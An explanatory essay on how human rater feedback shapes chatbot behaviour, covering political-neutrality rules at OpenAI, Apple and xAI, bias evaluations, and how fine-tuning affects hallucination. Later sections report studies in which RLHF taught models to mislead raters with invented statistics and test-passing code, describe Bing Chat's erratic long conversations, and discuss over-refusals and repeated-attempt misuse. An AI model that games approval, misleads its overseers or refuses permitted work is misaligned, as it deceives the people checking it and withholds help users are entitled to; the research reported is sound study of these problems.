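Suppose one user asks whether a country should abolish the death penalty, and another asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism. People disagree about the death penalty largely because they hold different values. Vaccines are also a political subject, but the evidence on the autism question is lopsided, because large studies have found no link.

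| Meaning of "neutral" | Should a country abolish the death penalty? | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| States no opinion | Describes the debate and recommends nothing | Withholds a conclusion that the evidence supports |
| Presents each side fairly | Gives the best case for each side | Gives the claim the little weight its evidence deserves |
| Treats mirrored requests alike | Writes equally good essays for and against | Writes a misleading essay as willingly as an accurate one |
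| Looks unslanted to readers of different politics | Possible for many readers | Unlikely, because some readers reject the finding |

A careful answer about the death penalty can come close to meeting all four standards. The standards conflict when a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of abolition. A chatbot that writes the essay presents only one side, but it still treats users alike if it would argue equally well for keeping the penalty when another user asked. If it adds a paragraph of counterarguments to only one of the two essays, that essay is more balanced, but the chatbot has treated the two users differently. If it refuses to write either essay, it has stated no opinion and treated both users alike, but it has given neither of them any information about the death penalty.

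For questions about vaccines, most of the standards of neutrality conflict with accuracy. The exception is fair presentation, provided "fair" means presenting each view in proportion to the evidence for it. Someone then has to weigh that evidence, which a rater with three minutes and no medical training can't do.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, but it is part of a dispute about values. Whether a state should make vaccines compulsory is a question of values that depends on a factual one. A rater has to separate the factual part from the value part before applying any of the four standards.

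### OpenAI's rules for "culture war" questions

On February 16, 2023, the day after Google's email, OpenAI published some of its rules for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reports that right-wing commentators had been accusing the chatbot of liberal bias, partly because it had refused to argue for using more fossil fuels. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the published part was three pages long and dated July 2022. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, adds that OpenAI had updated its guidelines in December, soon after ChatGPT's release, and that its examples of "culture war" topics included abortion and transgender rights.

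OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to offer to describe some of the viewpoints on a controversial topic and to break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. It should not side with a party or judge a group as good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for a position, ChatGPT should usually write it, and for fossil fuels it should do so "without qualifiers". OpenAI made an exception for ideas that had led to massive loss of life, such as slavery and genocide. ChatGPT could describe the arguments people had made for them in the past but could not argue for them in its own voice.

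Raters therefore had to keep opinions out of most answers but reward a wholly one-sided argument when a user asked for one. In *Response to OpenAI’s How AI systems should behave*, Boucher (2023) tried the fossil fuel request that month. ChatGPT began with a disclaimer that it could not take a position on a controversial issue, gave some arguments, and ended with a passage that started with "However".

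A single try proves little, but OpenAI's account of its training suggests how this could happen. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that OpenAI can't write instructions for every request, so raters judge a range of examples and the model generalises from them. One of the company's sample instructions was to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". If raters reward disclaimers in answers to "Is oil good or bad?", the model may learn to add them to requested essays too.

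In *The politics of AI*, Brookings researchers report confirming in mid-April 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about Donald Trump. By early May, it would write one about Trump too. A rater who saw only the refusal might have thought it was sensible caution about a divisive subject. Recognizing the unfairness required comparing the refusal with the Biden poem, so rating answers one at a time is a poor way to correct it.

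OpenAI later wrote a much longer rulebook, the *Model Spec*. It intended the first draft (2024) to guide researchers and the people who create data for RLHF. By February 2025 the rulebook had reached 187 pages and allowed ChatGPT to discuss more controversial topics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. It covers the model's behaviour in general, whereas the three pages from 2022 covered only politics and controversy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company aims for ChatGPT to be objective by default and to help users explore several perspectives.

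### Apple's list of sensitive topics

Apple's political rules became public in September 2025, when Politico reported on two leaked sets of guidelines for people rating an unreleased Apple chatbot. The raters worked for TransPerfect, a contractor with about 200 people on the project in Barcelona. They used one set from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office.

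According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple removed passages on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" from its guidelines. Apple also added diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. The new version mentioned Trump 11 times instead of three, but Apple had not changed how the model should ultimately behave regarding him.

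Apple told Politico that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses to evaluate its models. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims false, saying his company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. In these statements, neither Apple nor Shawe denied the specific wording changes.

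The wording of rating guidelines can affect ratings even if the policy behind it stays the same. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) quotes Apple's old guidelines, which classed intolerance as harmful and defined it to include "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". A rater could reasonably have applied that definition to an answer setting out the case against corporate diversity programmes. The new guidelines still treat discrimination as harmful but call DEI controversial, so the same rater would be more likely to accept the answer as one side of a dispute.

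MobileSyrup sees the revision as a response to Trump's campaign against DEI. AppleInsider's *Apple’s AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* considers it a routine update to a list of current concerns, and Wynne, in *Regarding Apple’s AI guidelines shift*, calls it a correction, because reasonable people disagree about DEI. The old definition came close to deciding a contested question for the raters, so Wynne's view of the result is reasonable. But political pressure can also lead a company to make a defensible change, and the two documents can't show Apple's motive.

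Apple's list of controversial topics includes both vaccines and gun control, and an answer about gun control usually should give more than one view. According to AppleInsider, raters should pay close attention to answers on these topics and expect more consideration, context and evidence in them. A rater who follows this will check an answer about vaccines and autism more carefully, which should make the ratings more accurate. But a rater who takes "controversial" in its everyday sense may expect two sides and mark down a correct answer for giving only one.

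Both versions of Apple's guidelines included the request "can you tell me why Trump supporters are so radical?" In the old version, Apple called this a potential example of discrimination based on political affiliation. In the new one, it told raters to scrutinise the word "radical", because calling a whole group radical can be stereotyping. That is good advice for a question about any party's supporters, but if raters see it applied only to Trump's, some may examine questions about his opponents less closely. Adding the same question about the other party's supporters would prevent this.

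iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* reports that the raters, who judged about 30 prompts a day, also had to watch for mentions of Apple executives such as Tim Cook. A chatbot could come out of this training balanced between political parties and still favour the company that made it.

### What xAI told its tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, calls its raters "AI tutors". CBS News summarises some of their instructions, which Business Insider obtained. The tutors were to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok should not impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also draws on Business Insider, adds that xAI told its reviewers to challenge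 answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

The rule against inventing merit for both sides is useful because it would stop a tutor from asking for balance on whether vaccines cause autism. But the rule depends heavily on who decides that a side has no merit.

Telling raters to look for one kind of slant can create a slant even if every correction they make is justified. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers lean left without good reason and another 10% lean right without good reason. Raters who are looking for left-leaning answers catch 80% of those but only 40% of the right-leaning ones. If training then corrects everything they caught, 2% of answers still lean left and 6% lean right, even though the raters flagged only real bias.

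The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The test can't isolate the effect of the tutors' work, because xAI also changes Grok's behaviour through its system prompt.

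Grok once generated the statement "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", which Markey, a Democratic senator, quoted in a letter to AI companies. This is weak evidence of how xAI trained Grok, because a chatbot can generate plausible but false statements about its own training, just as it can about other subjects.

The US government may now read such instructions. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy chatbots with partisan bias, which the order identified with DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism", according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. Companies can show neutrality by disclosing some of the internal policies that guide their chatbots, according to FIPA's *Trump’s order to block woke AI in government*. Guidance issued in December 2025 requires contractors to give agencies information on how they build, train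 or modify their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A company that sells to the government therefore has a reason to write rules for raters that officials will approve of, whether or not those rules make answers fairer.

### How readers see the answers

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, which produced about 180,000 judgements. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this slant too, although Republicans thought it was stronger.

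The researchers also instructed the models to answer neutrally. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, readers saw less slant in them, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. Because the models could already write answers that people found more neutral, a company wouldn't need raters to rewrite them. It could instead generate one answer with the instruction and one without, and have raters compare the two.

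An ambivalent answer looks less slanted even when the ambivalence isn't justified. If a chatbot hedged about whether vaccines cause autism, some readers would find the answer fairer, but it would leave all readers worse informed. A company that trained its chatbot only on ratings of perceived slant would reward that hedging, so it would need to check facts separately.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

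Companies now do most of this measuring with AI graders. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, asking about each topic from five political positions. On the border, for instance, the neutral version asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one mentions "racist border militarization". The model GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer for five faults:

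- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The list covers more than one meaning of neutrality. OpenAI counted needless refusals as bias, so models were penalized for the easiest way to avoid giving an opinion, which is refusing to answer. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote didn't score zero, so part of each score reflects how strict the grader is.

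All the models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their neutrality the most. When a model amplified the user's stance, the fault was much like the flattery that OpenAI's raters look for in Project Lily. This suggests that a company can reduce some political bias by training its chatbot not to echo users.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers, including those about recipes, homework and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one answer in 100 concerns politics, up to 1% of political answers could be biased under the same estimate. One of the tested models did the grading, and OpenAI wrote the definitions, questions and reference answers, so an outside group with its own definitions could get quite different figures.

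### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests whether a model treats opposing political views equally. Researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to defend Democratic health policy and another to defend the Republican one. The tasks included essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped equally in both cases, with similar depth and evidence, and recorded whether its answers acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

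| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. All these models have since had successors.

The table shows that a model can be even-handed, in the sense of treating paired prompts alike, without often acknowledging opposing views. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often but differed greatly in even-handedness. Grok 4 treated nearly all pairs alike but left opposing views out of two thirds of its answers, which is reasonable if users had asked for one-sided essays.

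The percentages make the ranking look more certain than it is. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", so the company had an interest in looking neutral. However, it also released the questions and grading instructions for others to check.

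When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, GPT-5 and the original grader agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Much of that human agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. If two people each pass 90% of pairs, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17. The real pass rate may differ, but people evidently find it hard to agree on whether two political answers are equally good.

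AI graders may agree more than human raters because they share a view of what counts as neutral, but they still differed on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A user who wanted an essay and got a polite summary of the issue wasn't treated equally.

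Anthropic also trains for neutrality with few human raters. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is that Claude avoids personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Another is that it answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A third reads in part "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". When a user believes that vaccines cause autism, that trait conflicts with Anthropic's requirement that Claude stay accurate on any topic. The company calls the process experimental and revises the traits regularly.

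### Who the raters are

Human raters can sincerely follow a neutrality rule and still disagree about what is neutral, because an answer that matches a rater's own politics may look like common sense to them.

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5. They give 5 to an answer that leans their way, 4 to a balanced one and 1 to one that leans the other way:

| Answer | Score from left-wing raters | Score from right-wing raters | Average with equal numbers | Average with three left-wing raters to one right-wing |
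|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leans right | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters, the balanced answer wins even though no rater scores it highest. With three left-wing raters to one right-wing rater, it ties with the left-leaning answer, and with nine to one it loses by 4.6 to 4. These scores are invented, and the result depends on them. If partisans gave the balanced answer only 2, it would lose even on an evenly divided panel.

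A company could instead average each group's scores separately and use the lower average. The balanced answer then wins 4 to 1, regardless of group size. But this method would also give a low score to an accurate answer about vaccines if one group rejected the finding, so it suits only questions of value.

To use either method, the company has to know its raters' politics. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that reviewers' backgrounds could be a source of bias and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about them. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Apple's raters in Barcelona were judging answers about Trump's supporters. Foreign raters may be less partisan about American politics, but they may also miss a loaded phrase that an American would notice.

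Opinion polls are one way to see whose views a model's answers resemble. Polling organisations such as Pew ask carefully designed multiple-choice questions to measure the spread of opinion within different groups, as a speaker on OpenAI's forum explained. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put such questions to language models for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than models without that training did.

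This is consistent with raters passing on their views, but the training also changed the models in other ways, and the comparison didn't include the raters' own poll answers. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what users do. A chatbot that picks a liberal option when forced to choose may still write a fair essay for a conservative.

### When training for truth produces a slant

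Some of the slant may come from rewarding accuracy. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on collections of true and false statements, most of which had nothing to do with politics. The models then scored more than 13,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and tended to score the left-leaning ones higher. The gap was large on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

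One explanation is that the left-leaning statements on some topics fit the evidence better. Markey makes a political version of this argument when he accuses Republicans of mistaking "fact-based outcomes" for bias. This could explain part of the gap on climate, where the scientific evidence is lopsided. It is less convincing for a statement such as "unions deserve more power", which isn't true or false in the way a date is. The reward models may also have learned a link between factual and left-leaning writing from their pre-training text, or responded to a difference in style between the two sets of statements. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

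A company that finds such a gap could add examples that break the link between accuracy and political lean, such as accurate statements that conservatives tend to cite and false ones that appeal to the left. If it instead lowered the scores of left-leaning statements until the average gap closed, it would correct the bias on unions but make the model less accurate on climate.

Rules about balance can introduce their own slant. Equal length is easy to check, but Anthropic points out that one of two equally long answers can still use more persuasive language. Someone also has to decide which positions to include. An answer that divides its space between the Democratic and Republican positions on health insurance leaves out a tax-funded national health service, which many British readers would consider the obvious alternative. Anthropic's test has a similar limit because it deals mainly with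 American politics. It also counts every topic equally, whether or not voters care about it.

### Can any answer be neutral?

Complete neutrality is arguably impossible because writing an answer requires choices. Someone writing about the border has to choose which facts to include, how to order them, and what to call the people crossing it. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" each please one side, and both sides would find a newly coined term evasive. Declining to answer can also favor one side. If a chatbot won't discuss two candidates, one famous and one little known, the famous one loses almost nothing.

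*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) accepts this argument but proposes approximating neutrality, defined as "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", at three levels: a single answer, all the answers of one system, and all the AI models that people use. For single answers, it suggests sorting questions by type and choosing a technique to match. A chatbot could then set out several views on the death penalty and give a plain answer on vaccines, although whoever sorts the questions still makes a political judgement in borderline cases.

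People can often agree that one answer is less fair than another without agreeing on a perfect one, even though, as Anthropic concedes, there is no agreed definition of political bias. For example, hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that writes a poem about one president and refuses the same request about his rival. Such agreement counts against the sceptical objection that people who disagree about what is neutral will also disagree about which answers come close to it.

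Raters can help most with faults of that sort. If they see mirrored requests side by side and the panel includes people with different politics, they can find many unequal refusals, loaded words and missing arguments. They have much less influence over the whole set of models in use. If one company's chatbot leans left and another's leans right, the slants offset each other only for people who consult both, and a rater working on one chatbot can't make people do that.

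## What can this feedback fix, and what can it not?

Rater feedback works best on faults that recur in the same form across many questions, so corrections to tone carry over to more answers than corrections of fact do. Other faults remain because raters can't see them or because nobody asks a question that would reveal them before release.

### Which corrections carry over

A model can learn a style from few examples. LIMA's developers made a competitive assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 high-quality examples, according to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The developers suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it how to talk to users. *Gradual Learning* (2024) also cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning teaches the style of the examples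 more than their facts.

Raters can also teach a chatbot to question false premises or to ask what an unclear request means, and these habits carry over to many subjects because such requests look alike. A lesson doesn't carry over to requests that look different, so a chatbot that has learned to be careful about drug doses may still give confident advice about scuba diving.

Feedback can also fix some factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that RLHF and DPO make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. The pre-training text presumably contains both the myth and its refutation, so feedback only has to steer the model towards an answer it can already give.

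Xu and colleagues tested their two chatbots on 114 tasks that had not appeared in training, to see whether the feedback carried over. They scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with that of good answers. Training on rewrites raised BlenderBot 2's score from 15.3 to 17.0 but lowered SeeKeR's from 20.8 to 19.5. The measure is crude, since a good answer can use different words, but the scores give no sign that rewrites helped SeeKeR, the stronger chatbot, with new tasks.

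A factual correction covers little beyond the question it corrects. Suppose a rater changes the date in the answer that put Asaph Hall's discovery of the moons of Mars in 1887 to 1877, and the company trains the model on the rewrite. The model will probably now do better when someone rewords the question slightly, especially if the company adds several wordings to the training data. It may not do better on "Which astronomer discovered two moons in 1877?" Kalai and colleagues list among the causes of false answers the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The model may also get wrong how many years passed between Hall's discovery and the first Moon landing, because it has to retrieve the date and then calculate with it. The correction contains no information about when William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton.

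### When a true correction teaches false answers

A factual rewrite can also do harm, even if every word is true. Gekhman and colleagues studied this with PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized model from the family that Google put into Bard in May 2023.

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model could already produce. They put each question to it in 10 prompts, each with a different set of four sample questions and answers. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown to the model. For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the answer in their data.

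The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers. All the sets were the same size, but the share of unknown facts varied. The test used other questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and its accuracy on the test had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

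accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown facts, learning all of them lowers a model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured drop was similar, from 43.0% at the model's best to 38.8% after 50 passes. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions at its best about the facts that PaLM 2-S had originally known most reliably. After 50 passes, it correctly answered 55.8% of them.

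Learning the locations of unfamiliar places even made the model worse at seemingly unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a habit as well as the facts. Each unknown example trains it to give a specific answer it has no basis for, and it then does the same on other questions.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar form. In its experiments, the model forgot more when the new facts overlapped more with those it had already learned.

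Gekhman and colleagues' results are consistent with both the interference and habit explanations. In their formula, the harm from unknown examples falls from 8.3 to 3.0 for kinds of question that were not in the training data. We would expect this from interference, since those questions have less in common with the new facts. But the benefit of known examples also falls, from 7.3 to 3.2, so perhaps any training has less effect on unfamiliar kinds of question. The habit explanation also more easily explains why there is any harm on these questions. Both causes could easily operate together.

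Google asked its staff to rewrite wrong answers on subjects they understood well, which is a good way to collect facts the model lacks. But one wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan. Training on facts like this gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right. A company could therefore ask its chatbot the same question many times and train on a rater's correction only if the right answer turns up at least once.

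The experiment used one model and very short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that found the same effect in long answers and in individual claims within training examples. Companies have also acted on the finding. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that agreed with what the model had learned in pre-training.

### Why chatbots guess

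Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Kalai and colleagues trace a model's false statements to pre-training. Suppose someone uses a language model to sort true statements from false ones by checking whether it gives each statement a high enough probability. They prove that the share of false statements the model generates must be at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. A model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and 364 dates are wrong for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear there only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

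This applies to a model before any post-training. Post-training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives only partial credit. On those nine, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a company that picks the model with the best scores will pick one that guesses.

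Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty for a mistake is one point, and the 30% guess now has an expected score of −0.4. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points.

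The proposal is about tests, but raters can create the same incentive to guess. If a rater can't check a birthday, "September 30" looks more helpful than "I don't know". By the earlier arithmetic for careless ratings, if raters prefer the definite date 80% of the time, RLHF can raise the share of the model's answers that are guesses from 50% to 94%. Kalai and colleagues make a strong case that the incentive exists, but they didn't train a model under the new scoring to measure how much it would reduce guessing.

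### Errors that sound confident

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence that people penalise refusals more than factual errors. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by chatbots, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, and much more than a factual error did.

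In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the chatbots to answer either cautiously or with great authority. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found these shares of answers with a factual error:

| Manner of the answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
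|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues counted the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers counted the fewest. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so the differences they found between kinds could be chance. The gap between their counts and the crowdworkers' is much too large to be chance, although the researchers acknowledge that they weren't unbiased judges.

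Crowdworkers also gave assertive answers higher scores for quality (correlation 0.68). A reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward an authoritative manner, which would make the remaining errors harder for the next group of raters to find. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than another model of the same quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

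Crowdworkers received £0.60 to check two answers for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. It used two tasks with independently established right answers.

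In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once with a reward model based on LMArena votes and once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated human raters, who in a trial run had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

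35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers people approved | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, LMArena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
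| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that, for the version trained on LMArena votes, approval rose 9.4 points while correctness fell 1.8 points. In the second row, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

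After training, the reading model invented more plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people wrote, even when they failed more thorough ones. Nobody had asked for these changes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

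People had only three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They therefore had to depend on the model's argument. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. But contractors have had to check Bard's answers in as little as three minutes, so the time limit wasn't far-fetched.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements).

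### Would better raters solve this?

More skill and care help people find errors, as the difference between Hosking and colleagues and their crowdworkers shows. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. More time also helps. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

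But none of this fully solves the problem. People without a time limit also made the judgements behind the second row of the table, and training on those judgements still produced a more misleading model. Paying readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one didn't prevent the problem either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so their study can't show how much a true expert would have gained.

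A company can also have another model help raters, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite side in a debate. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. It should be most useful when it directs the rater to something they can check, such as the line in the passage that contradicts the argument. If the model only gives its own verdict, the rater has to judge that verdict as well as the original answer.

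### Rare questions and deliberate misuse

Even a perfect rater can correct only the answers they see. Suppose one typical question in 10,000 gets a faulty answer. If testers ask 10,000 typical questions before release, there is a 37% chance that they never see the fault. If the public then asks 10 million questions a day, about 1,000 will get a faulty answer.

People who want to misuse a chatbot can repeat a request, reword it or surround it with a story until the chatbot complies. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time looks safe to a rater who tries it once, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction to be cautious raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and they warned that the same kind of control could help someone bypass a model's safeguards.

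Xu and colleagues, who collected their feedback from paid crowdworkers, warned that members of the public might deliberately use feedback to teach a chatbot misinformation or toxic language. A company that trains on public ratings therefore has to screen them, which is harder than screening the work of contractors it can identify.

### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023, while Google's staff were correcting Bard, Microsoft was letting selected users try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, reported that 71% of these users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up.

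The trouble appeared in long conversations. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that a long exchange with the chatbot unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* described conversations that ended angrily after users questioned the chatbot's answers, claims that it was sentient, and one session that ended with pleas for help.

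Microsoft said these problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and gave two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to reply in the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that producing that style took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't encounter it.

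The explanation is plausible, because a chatbot's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. One slightly dramatic reply makes another more likely, and the user may respond in kind. A rater who scores single answers to single questions doesn't see this build up. No one can test every possible conversation either. If a user could send just 10 kinds of message at each step, there would be 100,000 different conversations of five messages and a million billion of 15.

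Within days, without waiting for more ratings, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions and answers per session, after which the chatbot started again without the earlier text, and to 50 per day. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Conversations that long were so rare that the 71% approval rate would hardly have changed even if everyone in them had been unhappy, so the rate was of little use as a warning.

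The limit dealt with the fault immediately, but only by preventing the conversations in which it occurred. The model did not get better at handling those conversations, and anyone with a good reason to ask a sixth question had to start over. Microsoft also planned to give users more control over tone and said it would explore raising the limits as feedback came in.

### Corrections that later training undoes

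A corrected fault can return, because further training changes the parameters that hold the correction. For example, further training made Llama 2 worse at rhyming. The 2026 research on interference suggests that a correction is most at risk when the company later trains the model on similar material, so new examples about the moons of Saturn might disturb a corrected date for the moons of Mars.

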